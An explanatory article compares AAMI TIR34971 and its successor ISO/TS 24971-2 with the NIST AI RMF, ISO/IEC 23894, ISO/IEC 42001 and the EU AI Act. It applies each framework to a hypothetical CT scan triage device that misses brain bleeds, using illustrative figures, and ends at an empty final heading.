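# AAMI TIR34971 compared with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC AI standards and the EU AI Act

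## The medical-device guide and the three general frameworks

AAMI TIR34971 is a guide to risk management for medical devices that use machine learning, meaning they contain a model trained on data. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published it in March 2023 for the narrow purpose of helping manufacturers apply ISO 14971, the international standard that sets the risk management process for medical devices, to these devices. The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes the guide in Britain as BS/AAMI 34971. In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification that drew on the guide and covers the same subject.

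A manufacturer of such a device will also come across three frameworks written for AI in general: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework and two international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. These help an organisation manage its AI work, whatever it makes, while the medical documents start from one device and the injuries it could cause.

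AAMI (2023) describes itself as a nonprofit of more than 10,000 healthcare technology professionals, founded in 1967. It has no regulatory powers, but the device industry relies heavily on its standards, which volunteer experts write.

### Market routes and basic terms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most moderate-risk devices seek clearance by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the separate De Novo route, and the riskiest devices generally need premarket approval, usually with clinical data.

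The EU has no central agency that approves devices. The manufacturer compiles technical documentation and goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before sale. For most devices above the lowest risk class, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the device. Both US and EU regulators expect a documented risk management process, and manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971 to provide one.

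The standard's vocabulary recurs in everything that follows:

- **Harm:** injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- **Hazard:** a potential source of harm.
- **Hazardous situation:** a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard.
- **Risk control:** the decisions and measures that bring a risk down to a specified level or hold it there.
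- **Residual risk:** the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put risk controls in place.

If software misses a bleed on a brain scan, the wrong output is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises when a doctor relies on that output and sends the patient home, and the harm is the injury from the untreated bleed. A second reading by a radiologist would be a risk control. Some bleeds will still go undetected, and the chance of injury from those is the residual risk.

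### From a white paper to an international specification

The guide goes back to a white paper that AAMI and BSI wrote together in 2020. Its conclusions appear in the introduction to BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), the British edition of TIR34971. The white paper identified three ways in which devices that learn from data differ from traditional rule-based ones:

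- **Learning:** the device can accumulate data and draw on them in ways that may benefit patients.
- **Autonomy:** the device may change its processes and outputs in response to what it has learned, with less oversight from clinicians or none.
- **Inexplicability:** even well-trained clinicians may not understand the reasons for an output.

These differences make hazards harder to notice. Manufacturers often identify hazards from clinical knowledge and experience with similar devices, but BSI points out that this experience may be lacking for learning systems. The guide gives the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software learned to rely on the snow. An engineer working from the traditional list of device hazards (electric shock, leaking fluid, a frozen screen) would have had no reason to look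 for that.

The white paper called for guidance on applying ISO 14971 to AI, and AAMI first published a consensus report, CR34971, in 2022. A consensus report is a short document that a small group of experts can produce without the years of formal procedure a standard requires. A small task force from AAMI's AI committee wrote CR34971, and the full committee and BSI's risk specialists reviewed it. "We can't wait," Pat Baird, the committee's co-chair, told the trade magazine TechNation about fast-moving topics such as AI, though he conceded that a consensus report lacks some of the detail of a standard. In the same article, AAMI's Hae Choe said the report would become the basis for a technical information report, and then possibly for an international document.

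The guide was published as planned. BSI's catalogue dates TIR34971, formally titled *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (AAMI, 2023), to 14 March 2023. The British edition took effect on 31 May, and Barbella (2023) reported the joint publication in the trade press that August.

The international version took three more years. An ISO committee on quality management for medical devices prepared it with counterparts at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the European standards body CEN. The draft in ISO (2025) went to ballot from 28 August to 20 November 2025, and the revised text in ISO (2026) went to a second ballot from 26 February to 21 May 2026. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists the finished specification, ISO (2026), as published on 17 June 2026. Britain has adopted it as PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2, which BSI's *Medical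 devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* presents as a supplement to existing device standards.

In the second draft of the successor to TIR34971, ISO credits the American report with having "provided valuable input for this document", which claims only that the report had influence. The resemblance is still strong. The German standards institute's abstract of the project, in DIN's *Medical devices*, matches TIR34971's scope almost word for word. By the ballot stage, ISO had rewritten that passage and much else.

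Some of the rewriting changed the substance. In TIR34971, autonomy meant that a device could modify itself as it learned. In ISO's drafts, it means that a device can generate treatment options, select the best one and carry it out. The first ballot draft allowed for action without direct user involvement "but only with human oversight", while the second calls such oversight "critical" for safe use. ISO's introduction names unwanted bias among its topics but omits health inequity, which TIR34971 lists separately. The published scope excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

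### What the guide covers

Neither document provides a new risk management process or expands the requirements of ISO 14971, and BSI and ISO state this in nearly identical words. Both documents are commentaries that keep the clause numbers of ISO 14971, so a manufacturer can read the standard and the guide side by side.

| Clause | Matter |
|---|---|
| 4 | The risk management system: the process, management's duties, staff competence, the plan and the file of records |
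| 5 | Risk analysis: intended use and foreseeable misuse, characteristics that bear on safety, hazards and hazardous situations, an estimate of each risk |
| 6 | Risk evaluation: whether each risk is acceptable under criteria the manufacturer has set |
| 7 | Risk control: the choice of measures, their implementation and a check on the residual risk |
| 8 | Overall residual risk: whether the device's benefits outweigh everything that remains |
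| 9 | Review of the risk management work before release |
| 10 | Production and afterwards: collecting information from use, reviewing it and acting on it |

In the British edition of the guide, clause 5.3, on characteristics related to safety, takes up about six of the fifteen pages before the annexes. Clauses 6 to 10, which run from judging a risk to monitoring the device in use, take up about three in total. The guide is evidently meant to help manufacturers mainly with finding hazards. The risks it singles out concern data management, feature extraction (the choice of what in the data the model uses), training, evaluation, bias, health inequity, and information security.

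TIR34971 has four annexes. Annex A outlines the risk management process. Annex B is the most practical. Its tables list hazards specific to machine learning, events that can trigger them, and sequences that lead from a hazard to a hazardous situation and then to a harm, with a possible control. Annex C covers staff qualifications, and Annex D covers autonomous systems.

ISO rearranged this material by moving the long treatment of safety characteristics to an annex, adding an annex on bias, and moving the advice on staff into the main text. There ISO recommends a team that includes people who know machine-learning practice, computing platforms, algorithm testing, software validation, usability engineering and the clinical workflow. ISO added nothing on some points, including the duties of top management, for which the draft refers readers to ISO/TR 24971, the general guidance on ISO 14971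 for every kind of device.

### Legal weight

Guidance of this kind is not legally binding by itself. BSI warns that readers should not quote BS/AAMI 34971 as if it were a specification or a code of practice, and that complying with a British Standard does not give immunity from legal obligations. ISO 14971 has more legal weight in the EU because the European Commission has cited its European edition in the Official Journal under the Medical Device Regulation. This makes the European edition a harmonised standard, so manufacturers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A CEN technical specification does not carry this presumption.

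In the United States, a consensus standard gains legal standing through recognition by the FDA. A 1997 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the agency to recognise such standards, which manufacturers can then use to satisfy parts of a premarket submission. Use is voluntary, but according to AAMI, declaring conformity to a recognised standard may reduce the supporting test documentation that a submission needs.

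The FDA recognised the 2022 consensus report, CR34971, around New Year 2023. AAMI's Joe Lewelling called it the first AI-focused document the agency had recognised. FDA liaisons take part in the AAMI committee's work, including the development of that report, so the agency was endorsing a text it had helped to shape. The formal notice appeared in the Federal Register (2023) on 2 August and gave the report recognition number 13-124. Such delays are normal. In a bulletin about a later batch of standards, FDA (2023) told manufacturers that they could cite the new entries before the official notice appeared.

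The FDA announces changes to its list of recognised standards in notices headed *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*. The software tables in the notices of 7 August 2023, March 2024, June 2024, June 2025, February 2026 and August 2026 contain no entry for TIR34971 and no withdrawal of CR34971. The August 2026 notice does not list ISO/TS 24971-2 either, which was published about ten weeks earlier. The February 2026 notice does recognise another AAMI document on machine learning, CR515, a consensus report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices.

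These six notices do not fully establish the current position, because the FDA issued a further list in March 2025 and its searchable database also includes standards that it has decided to recognise but has not yet announced. A manufacturer relying on TIR34971 or ISO/TS 24971-2 in a submission should look up the current entry. The number 13-124 belongs to the older, less detailed consensus report and should not be used for either successor.

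### The three general frameworks

None of the general frameworks is specific to medicine, and they differ in what an organisation can do with them.

| Framework | Issuer and date | Written for | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST, January 2023 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC, February 2023 | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use products with AI | Guidance |
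| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Organisations that provide or use products or services with AI | Requirements that an auditor can certify |

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress told it to develop the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but no general federal law requires companies to adopt it, and NIST does not certify those that do. The agency added a companion document for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework itself to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These revisions would change the framework's content, but adoption would remain voluntary. Because the text may change, anyone who cites the framework in a device's technical file should give the version number.

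ISO/IEC 23894 adapts to AI the general risk management guidance in ISO 31000, which is meant for organisations of any kind. It gives advice but sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. In the drafts of its medical specification, ISO describes ISO/IEC 23894 as general guidance that does not specifically address medical devices, and notes that it defines risk differently from ISO 14971.

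ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI activities. An outside auditor can certify that system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits. Because the certificate covers only the management system, a device maker that holds one still has to show the FDA or a notified body that the device itself is safe.

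## One diagnostic device assessed under each framework

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This suits a single product, because an engineer can ask who might get hurt, how badly and how often. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC, 2023), follows the general standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be welcome or unwelcome. If a hospital buys scan-reading software, its risks in this sense include both the chance of a lawsuit and the chance of treating stroke patients sooner than planned.

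NIST's definition of risk is closer to the medical one but wider. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, defines risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which can be positive or negative. NIST counts harm to organisations, society and the planet as well as to individuals.

In a note to ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC warns that the different meanings of "risk" often confuse people setting up a conforming process. In the introduction to the second draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, ISO calls the objectives-based definition useful for organisational or business risk management, but keeps ISO 14971's definition for healthcare. A device company that uses both kinds of document should mark which meaning applies in each record, because "low risk" in a company-wide register might only mean that a lawsuit is unlikely to cost much.

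### Missed bleeds in 100,000 scans

Suppose a hospital network uses software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. (All the numbers here are invented.) The network takes 100,000 of these scans a year, and 2% of them show a bleed. The software's sensitivity, the share of real bleeds it flags, is 80% in one group of patients and 95% in everyone else. The group makes up 10% of patients and has bleeds as often as the rest.

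An annex to ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, which here means that a patient with a bleed waits in the ordinary queue because the software missed it. P2 is the chance that this situation leads to harm. Suppose the delay causes serious harm in 5% of missed bleeds.

| | Most patients | The group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
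| Scans a year | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Bleeds | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Missed bleeds | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| P1 per scan | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| Patients seriously harmed if P2 is 5% | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Patients seriously harmed if P2 is 1% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With P2 at 5%, the risk of serious harm is 1 in 20,000 scans for most patients and 1 in 5,000 for the group. The last row shows the risks if radiologists also read the unflagged scans promptly and this cuts P2 to 1%. Far fewer patients come to harm, but the group's risk per scan is still four times everyone else's, because prompt reading lowers both risks by the same factor.

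### The device under ISO 14971

The manufacturer first writes down the intended use, which is to help radiologists decide which adult head scans to read first. The software does not rule out a bleed. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a tired doctor on a night shift might mistake an unflagged scan for a clear one. The 5% figure for P2 would then be far too low, because nobody would look at the scan again soon.

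The manufacturer next identifies hazards. The most obvious is a missed bleed, but the software could also attach a result to the wrong patient or return it too late. The published ISO/TS 24971-2 supports this step with a table of hazards, harms and possible controls. In its review of the specification, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the certification organisation NSF considers this table the most practically valuable content. The table's 15 rows cover, among other things, poor data, bias, overtrust and overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases. According to ISO's draft, a manufacturer can detect overfitting by comparing the model's errors on training data with its errors on separate test data.

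The manufacturer then estimates each risk. P1 can come from a test on scans with known diagnoses, but a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If the test set included 50 bleeds from the group and the software found 40 of them, the measured sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The software could then miss between about 22 and 66 of the group's bleeds a year. NSF's main criticism of the specification is that it lists problems such as sample size without developing them. The manufacturer therefore has to find the statistical methods elsewhere.

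P2 is harder to estimate, because a new device has no injury records. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use that list in evaluating and controlling the risk. In practice, this means judging the risk by the severity of those consequences. A cautious manufacturer could also set P2 to 1, which in the example gives a ceiling of 130 seriously harmed patients a year. That figure is surely much too high, but it doesn't depend on guessing how often delay injures people.

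ISO 14971 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Top management must define a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and the manufacturer records those criteria in its risk management plan. Suppose the company accepts serious harm in no more than 1 in 10,000 scans. The example's risk across all patients is about 1 in 15,000, which passes. The group's risk is 1 in 5,000, which fails, but the manufacturer will discover this only if it calculates the group's risk separately. Prompt reading lowers the group's risk to 1 in 25,000, so the group also passes and the fourfold gap no longer affects the result.

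ISO's draft distinguishes these criteria from the acceptance criteria for the device's performance, which it says manufacturers should set at the start of development so that test results cannot influence them. For example, a team that already had the results might require 93% sensitivity overall, which the software meets with 93.5%, and avoid requiring 90% in every group.

Under ISO 14971, inherently safe design is the preferred risk control, followed by protective measures in the device or its manufacture, then safety information and training for users. For the bleed software, a design change might be retraining the model on more scans from the group. If that raised the group's sensitivity to 95%, the software would miss 100 bleeds a year and, with P2 back at 5%, 5 patients would be seriously harmed. Retraining alone would therefore prevent less harm than prompt reading, but it would close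 the gap in sensitivity.

Prompt reading is a protective measure if the software enforces it, for instance with a timer that moves every unread scan to the front of the queue after 20 minutes. If the manual only tells hospitals to read unflagged scans promptly, the instruction is safety information, and the manufacturer is relying on hospital staff to follow it. Either way, the manufacturer has to verify that the control works and check whether it creates new hazards. For example, a timer could push a more urgent scan down the queue.

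The manufacturer could also exclude the group from the intended use. That would remove the group's risk from the file, but patients in the group would not get the faster reading.

After dealing with the individual risks, the manufacturer weighs the remaining risks together against the benefits, which in this case are earlier treatment of the 1,870 bleeds that the software flags. It must tell users about significant residual risks, which should include the lower sensitivity in the group. A review before release confirms that the manufacturer has carried out its plan.

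After release, the manufacturer collects information from use and acts on it. NSF reports that under ISO/TS 24971-2, where performance after release matters for safety, the plan should define what triggers retraining, when to roll back to an earlier version and how often to check for drift, a change in performance as patients or scanners change. The manufacturer also has to track versions of the device, the model and both sets of data.

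The rollback rules have to be based on results for the group as well as the total, though. Suppose a retrained version flags 96% of bleeds in most patients but only 70% in the group. It misses 132 bleeds a year (72 + 60), almost the same total as before, but misses in the group have risen by half. A rule based only on the total would probably not trigger a rollback.

### The device under NIST's framework

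NIST sorts its tasks into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the tasks, warns that they are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence. Organisations may choose which tasks to use, and the framework is open to both the manufacturer and the hospital.

The Govern function concerns the organisation. The hospital would list the bleed software in an inventory of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for it, train the staff and plan how to retire it safely. A manufacturer that had built its model on another company's would also plan for failures in the underlying model.

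Under Map, the team describes where and by whom the software will be used, what it cannot reliably detect and how people will oversee it. The team then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, beneficial or harmful. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

Measure is the NIST function closest to the calculation above. The team tests the software in conditions similar to the hospital's, shows that the residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and checks that the software can fail safely. Measure also covers security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. If the team cannot measure something, such as P2, it has to document that. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low, but its framework has no equivalent of ISO 14971's rule that the team then lists the possible consequences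 and continues the assessment from that list.

Under Manage, the team decides whether to proceed and how to respond to the most important risks. NIST's options include mitigating, avoiding, transferring or accepting a risk. A hospital could transfer some of its financial risk by buying insurance, but the same 6.5 patients would still be harmed, so insurance would not count as a risk control under ISO 14971. The team also considers alternatives that do not use AI, which here might mean hiring another radiologist for the night shift. Someone must have the means and the responsibility to switch the software off if it performs badly, and the monitoring plan must include ways for people to appeal against or override its results.

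### The device under ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

The process in ISO/IEC 23894 starts with defining the scope, context and criteria. For the bleed software, a hospital's objectives might be to treat every bleed within an hour and to keep its patients' trust. The hospital would identify its assets, the sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and consequences. It would then assess how serious and how likely the consequences are, compare the result with its criteria and choose how to treat the risk. Monitoring and record-keeping follow, and the hospital would consult the people concerned throughout.

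A missed bleed threatens both of the hospital's objectives, perhaps to different degrees. ISO/IEC suggests that affected people can help define fairness and decide where the system needs human oversight. It also advises hospitals and other users to keep records of how they use an AI system throughout its life, but notes that contracts or intellectual property may limit what a developer can learn about its customers' use. Such limits are an obstacle for the bleed software because the manufacturer cannot count misses after release unless hospitals share their final diagnoses.

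ISO/IEC 42001 requires similar work. An organisation must assess and treat its AI risks, and separately assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must also compare its chosen controls with a reference list in an annex and justify which ones it includes and leaves out. For the bleed software, the relevant controls would cover data quality, event logs, suppliers and information for users. An auditor checks these processes but does not decide whether 80% sensitivity is good enough.

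### What each method can miss

Suppose prompt reading worked perfectly and no missed bleed led to an injury. The software's miss rate would still be four times as high for the group, but the manufacturer would have little left to control under ISO 14971, which defines harm as injury or damage. TIR34971 and ISO/TS 24971-2 direct manufacturers to look for bias, but they do not expand the standard's requirements, so bias counts mainly as a possible cause of harm.

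The general frameworks treat unfairness as a concern in itself. NIST has a separate item for fairness and bias, ISO/IEC 23894 lists fairness and equitable outcomes among the effects to look for, and an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 covers effects on groups. None of them limits how large the gap between groups may be. NIST's item only calls for the organisation to evaluate fairness and document the results.

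NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice on its *Executive Summary* (2023). The planned removal of references to diversity, equity and inclusion is more likely to affect the category on workforce diversity than the fairness item, which does not use those words.

The methods also differ in how they treat privacy. ISO gives data as an example of property, so corrupting the scans counts as harm under ISO 14971 even if no patient is injured. Copying the scans without altering them fits the definition poorly, unless the disclosure leads to an injury. NIST's framework covers both cases because it has separate items for security and privacy.

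The hospital's duties are largely outside ISO 14971, which is for manufacturers and does not govern a clinician's decision to use a device in a particular procedure. Yet the reduction of P2 to 1% depends on the hospital having enough radiologists overnight. The three general frameworks apply to organisations that use AI, so the hospital can use them to address staffing, training and local checks.

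NIST's list lacks ISO 14971's rigor about injury. A hospital could work through the list without tracing how a missed bleed leads to a delay and then an injury. The list also doesn't require a manufacturer to try to fix the model before adding a warning to the manual.

Under both ISO 14971 and the NIST framework, the organisation decides what level of risk is acceptable and is expected to write it down. The manufacturer of the bleed software has to defend its limit of 1 in 10,000 to a reviewer at the FDA or a notified body, who can delay the device if the reasoning is poor. An organisation that follows the NIST framework voluntarily may never have to show its risk tolerance to anyone outside.

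### Crosswalks and the worry about duplicated work

Several organisations have published crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one framework to the parts of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists them, with entries for ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 but none for ISO 14971 or TIR34971, so a device company has to make that comparison itself. NIST does not endorse the documents compared with its framework, and it warns that a crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

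Crosswalks can match items loosely. The revised crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894, which NIST (2025) posted that August, places the assessment of likelihood under both Map and Measure. It lists no match for the clause on communication and consultation, although the NIST framework has items on collecting outside feedback and engaging with affected people. Microsoft's crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001, also hosted by NIST, pairs the item on setting the level of risk management with the clauses on risk assessment and treatment. Such pairings help a company find related paperwork, but they don't establish that one record will satisfy both documents.

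Independent comparisons are scarce. *An Evaluation of Risk Management Standards and Frameworks for Assuring Data Security* (Jayaneththi, Mc Caffery and Regan, 2024) used eight criteria to score nine documents, including ISO 14971, the British edition of TIR34971, ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework. It found that none specifically addressed data security for medical AI, and that only ISO/IEC 27005, an information security standard, gave a structured method for calculating risk.

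The study's question was narrow, and a single researcher did the scoring, as its authors acknowledge. It also left out ISO/TR 24971, the general companion to ISO 14971, which contains example risk matrices. Still, the finding about calculation agrees with NSF's complaint about the newer specification. A manufacturer can follow any of the four methods in this comparison and still have to work out for itself how to quantify its risks.

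When NIST's framework was new, the trade publication BioWorld raised the concern that medical software developers might have to satisfy it on top of the FDA's rules, because it applies to every sector. BioWorld said this duplication could greatly complicate their work.

The fear looks overstated for NIST's framework, which is voluntary. NIST tells organisations to follow their sector's existing rules on risk criteria and tolerance, so the manufacturer of the bleed software could use its ISO 14971 criteria as its tolerance for patient harm. NSF similarly says that manufacturers can adopt ISO/TS 24971-2 within their existing risk management system.

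ISO/IEC 42001 adds work because certification requires its own audit, but much of the evidence can be reused. For example, the count of missed bleeds by patient group belongs in the ISO 14971 risk estimate and can also go into NIST's fairness evaluation and an ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment. The company would still have to judge separately whether 1 in 25,000 is safe enough and whether a fourfold gap is fair.

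## The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices

In the EU, whether that fourfold gap is fair will become a legal question. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices. These requirements protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. They were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but a July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 August 2028.

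### When a device counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body. The bleed software meets both conditions because it is itself a device, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) puts software that informs a diagnosis in at least class IIa, which requires a notified body.

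The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board explained this test in joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, in June 2025. A device that is "high-risk" under the AI Act keeps its MDR class, so a class IIa device is still medium-risk under the MDR. A class I app whose maker declares conformity without outside review is not high-risk under Article 6(1). Software that a hospital builds for itself under the MDR's in-house exemption is not high-risk under that article either, although it could miss as many bleeds as a commercial product.

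For AI built into a larger device, the European Parliament and Council have narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The component must either be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or endanger health and safety if it fails. A scanner feature that sets the radiation dose would qualify because a malfunction could injure the patient, but one that only makes scheduling more convenient would not.

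Some triage software may be high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III of the Act, a separate list of high-risk uses. Annex III includes emergency healthcare patient triage systems, which arguably covers software that reorders scans in an emergency department. Under the Omnibus, a system in both categories follows the conformity procedure for devices, but it is less clear which start date applies. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for devices, so the maker of the bleed software would be wise to plan for the earlier date. A public hospital using an Annex III system must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, a duty that does not apply to systems that are high-risk only as devices.

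### Article 9 beside ISO 14971

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, almost exactly as ISO 14971 does. Manufacturers can therefore use the estimate of 1 in 5,000 for the disadvantaged group unchanged in the AI Act file. The risk management steps in Article 9 are also familiar from ISO 14971.

| Step | Article 9 of the AI Act | ISO 14971 |
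|---|---|---|
| Identify | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Hazards and hazardous situations that could lead to harm |
| Estimate and evaluate | Risks in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | The same, judged against criteria in the risk management plan |
| Control | Design first, then mitigation and control measures, then information and training | Inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then safety information and training |
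| Test | Against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | Verify that each control is in place and works |
| Judge what remains | The residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must be acceptable | The same, with the overall residual risk weighed against the benefits |
| After release | Evaluate risks that appear in monitoring data | Collect and review information from use, and act on it |

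The biggest difference is in the first row. The Act doesn't define harm, and device manufacturers now have to judge the severity of harms such as discrimination, for which they have no established scale.

Another difference is that Article 9 does not mention benefits. Under ISO 14971, the maker of the bleed software can weigh the remaining risk against the benefit of treating 1,870 bleeds a year earlier. It is unclear whether, under the AI Act, the maker can justify a higher miss rate in one group by a benefit that goes mostly to other patients.

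Article 9 also requires risks to be reduced through design "as far as technically feasible". In the example, prompt reading alone brought the group's risk within the company's limit, so a manufacturer following only ISO 14971 could have stopped there. Under Article 9, it would also have to retrain the model if suitable scans were available. The MDR already imposes a similar duty, requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

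Article 9 of the Act is narrower than ISO 14971 in one respect. It covers only risks that the provider (the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market) can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. ISO 14971 also covers risks that the manufacturer cannot reduce, which stay in the file as residual risk.

The Act also requires providers to set performance thresholds in advance, whereas ISO's draft specification only advised manufacturers to fix performance criteria before seeing results. Providers must consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

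Article 9(10) allows a company with risk management duties under other EU law to combine that process with the one the AI Act requires. A device maker can keep one risk file and extend it to cover fundamental rights. The European Parliament and Council describe this clause as a way to reduce the compliance burden, and have given the Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on using it.

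### What the Act adds to device practice

Besides addressing fundamental rights, the Act sets detailed requirements for data governance and bias, logging, and human oversight. The European Commission's Flora Giorgio has described such elements as "currently not covered by MDR". This fairly describes the MDR's text, but manufacturers who follow ISO 14971 with TIR34971 already do some of this work.

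Because the AI Act protects fundamental rights, it directly covers a device that misses a larger share of cases in one patient group than in another, even if nobody is injured. ISO 14971 does not directly cover this. The Act sets no limit on how large the difference may be.

Practice has moved furthest ahead of the MDR in data governance. Article 10 of the Act makes checks like those in TIR34971 compulsory and more specific. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine them for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe performance for specific groups where appropriate, so a buyer of the bleed software should be able to see how its sensitivity differs between groups.

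Checking for such gaps can require sensitive data. If the group in the example were an ethnic minority, the manufacturer would need to know patients' ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. A new Article 4a, added by the European Parliament and Council, lets providers process such data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep them from being passed to others, and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

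Article 4a extends the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, so a hospital could check whether its missed bleeds differ by ethnicity. The hospital could not send the patient-level data to the manufacturer under this article, though it could presumably send anonymous totals. The deletion rule makes it harder for a manufacturer to track the gap across several retrained versions.

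The Act's logging duty is mostly new. Article 12 requires a device to record events automatically so that providers and users can spot risks and monitor the system. ISO 14971 has no such requirement. For the bleed software, a record of when doctors opened each unflagged scan would be especially useful. The estimate that only 1% of missed bleeds lead to serious harm depends on doctors reading these scans promptly, and the log would show whether they do.

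Article 14 sets a design requirement for human oversight that addresses the concerns about autonomy and overtrust in TIR34971 and ISO/TS 24971-2. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too readily, override its outputs and stop it.

The Act also covers devices that use large language models or generative AI, which ISO/TS 24971-2 excludes. The Omnibus gives generative systems their own code in the list that sets which kinds of AI a notified body may assess.

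### One assessment under two laws

Article 43(3) makes the AI Act's requirements part of the conformity assessment under the device law, so a manufacturer does not need separate certificates from two notified bodies. The Act also allows a single set of technical documentation and a single EU declaration of conformity. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, cites Question 27 of MDCG 2025-6 as confirmation that the procedure is integrated.

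In the AI part of the assessment, the notified body can examine the training, validation and test data, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If other reasonable means of checking fail, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also assesses the provider's quality management system for AI, which the provider can integrate into its existing one for devices.

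Some shortcuts in the Omnibus will not help most device makers. The European Parliament and Council confirm that manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body where the law for their product allows this, but the MDR does not allow it for devices in class IIa and above. Products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

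Notified bodies already designated for medical devices can assess compliance with the AI requirements if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus entering into force, that is, by late January 2028.

Team-NB doubts that the system will be ready. It says designation may not begin until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, and it warns of bottlenecks towards the deadline. Its members would do this work, so they have an interest in more time. Still, manufacturers cannot get an AI assessment until a body has the authority to give one.

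### Why ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not enough

Under Article 40, a provider gets a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not have that status. Neither does the European edition of ISO 14971, because the Commission cited it for the MDR, not for the AI Act.

The content of the existing international standards is also a problem. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, explains that the Act needs standards about the risks an AI product poses to people, while the existing ones are largely about an organisation's management and objectives. The centre had already found gaps in the available standards in a 2023 analysis.

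The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are therefore writing their own standards. The two most relevant drafts are prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The quality management draft went out for public comment in October 2025. Neither gives a presumption of conformity unless it becomes a finished standard and the Commission cites it.

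Work on the harmonised standards is late, which the European Parliament and Council give as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They have also told the Commission to request standards or other documents that would help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together. Device makers could eventually have one text to follow for both. Until then, Team-NB expects the lack of harmonised standards to make assessments more complex.

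### What the Digital Omnibus changed

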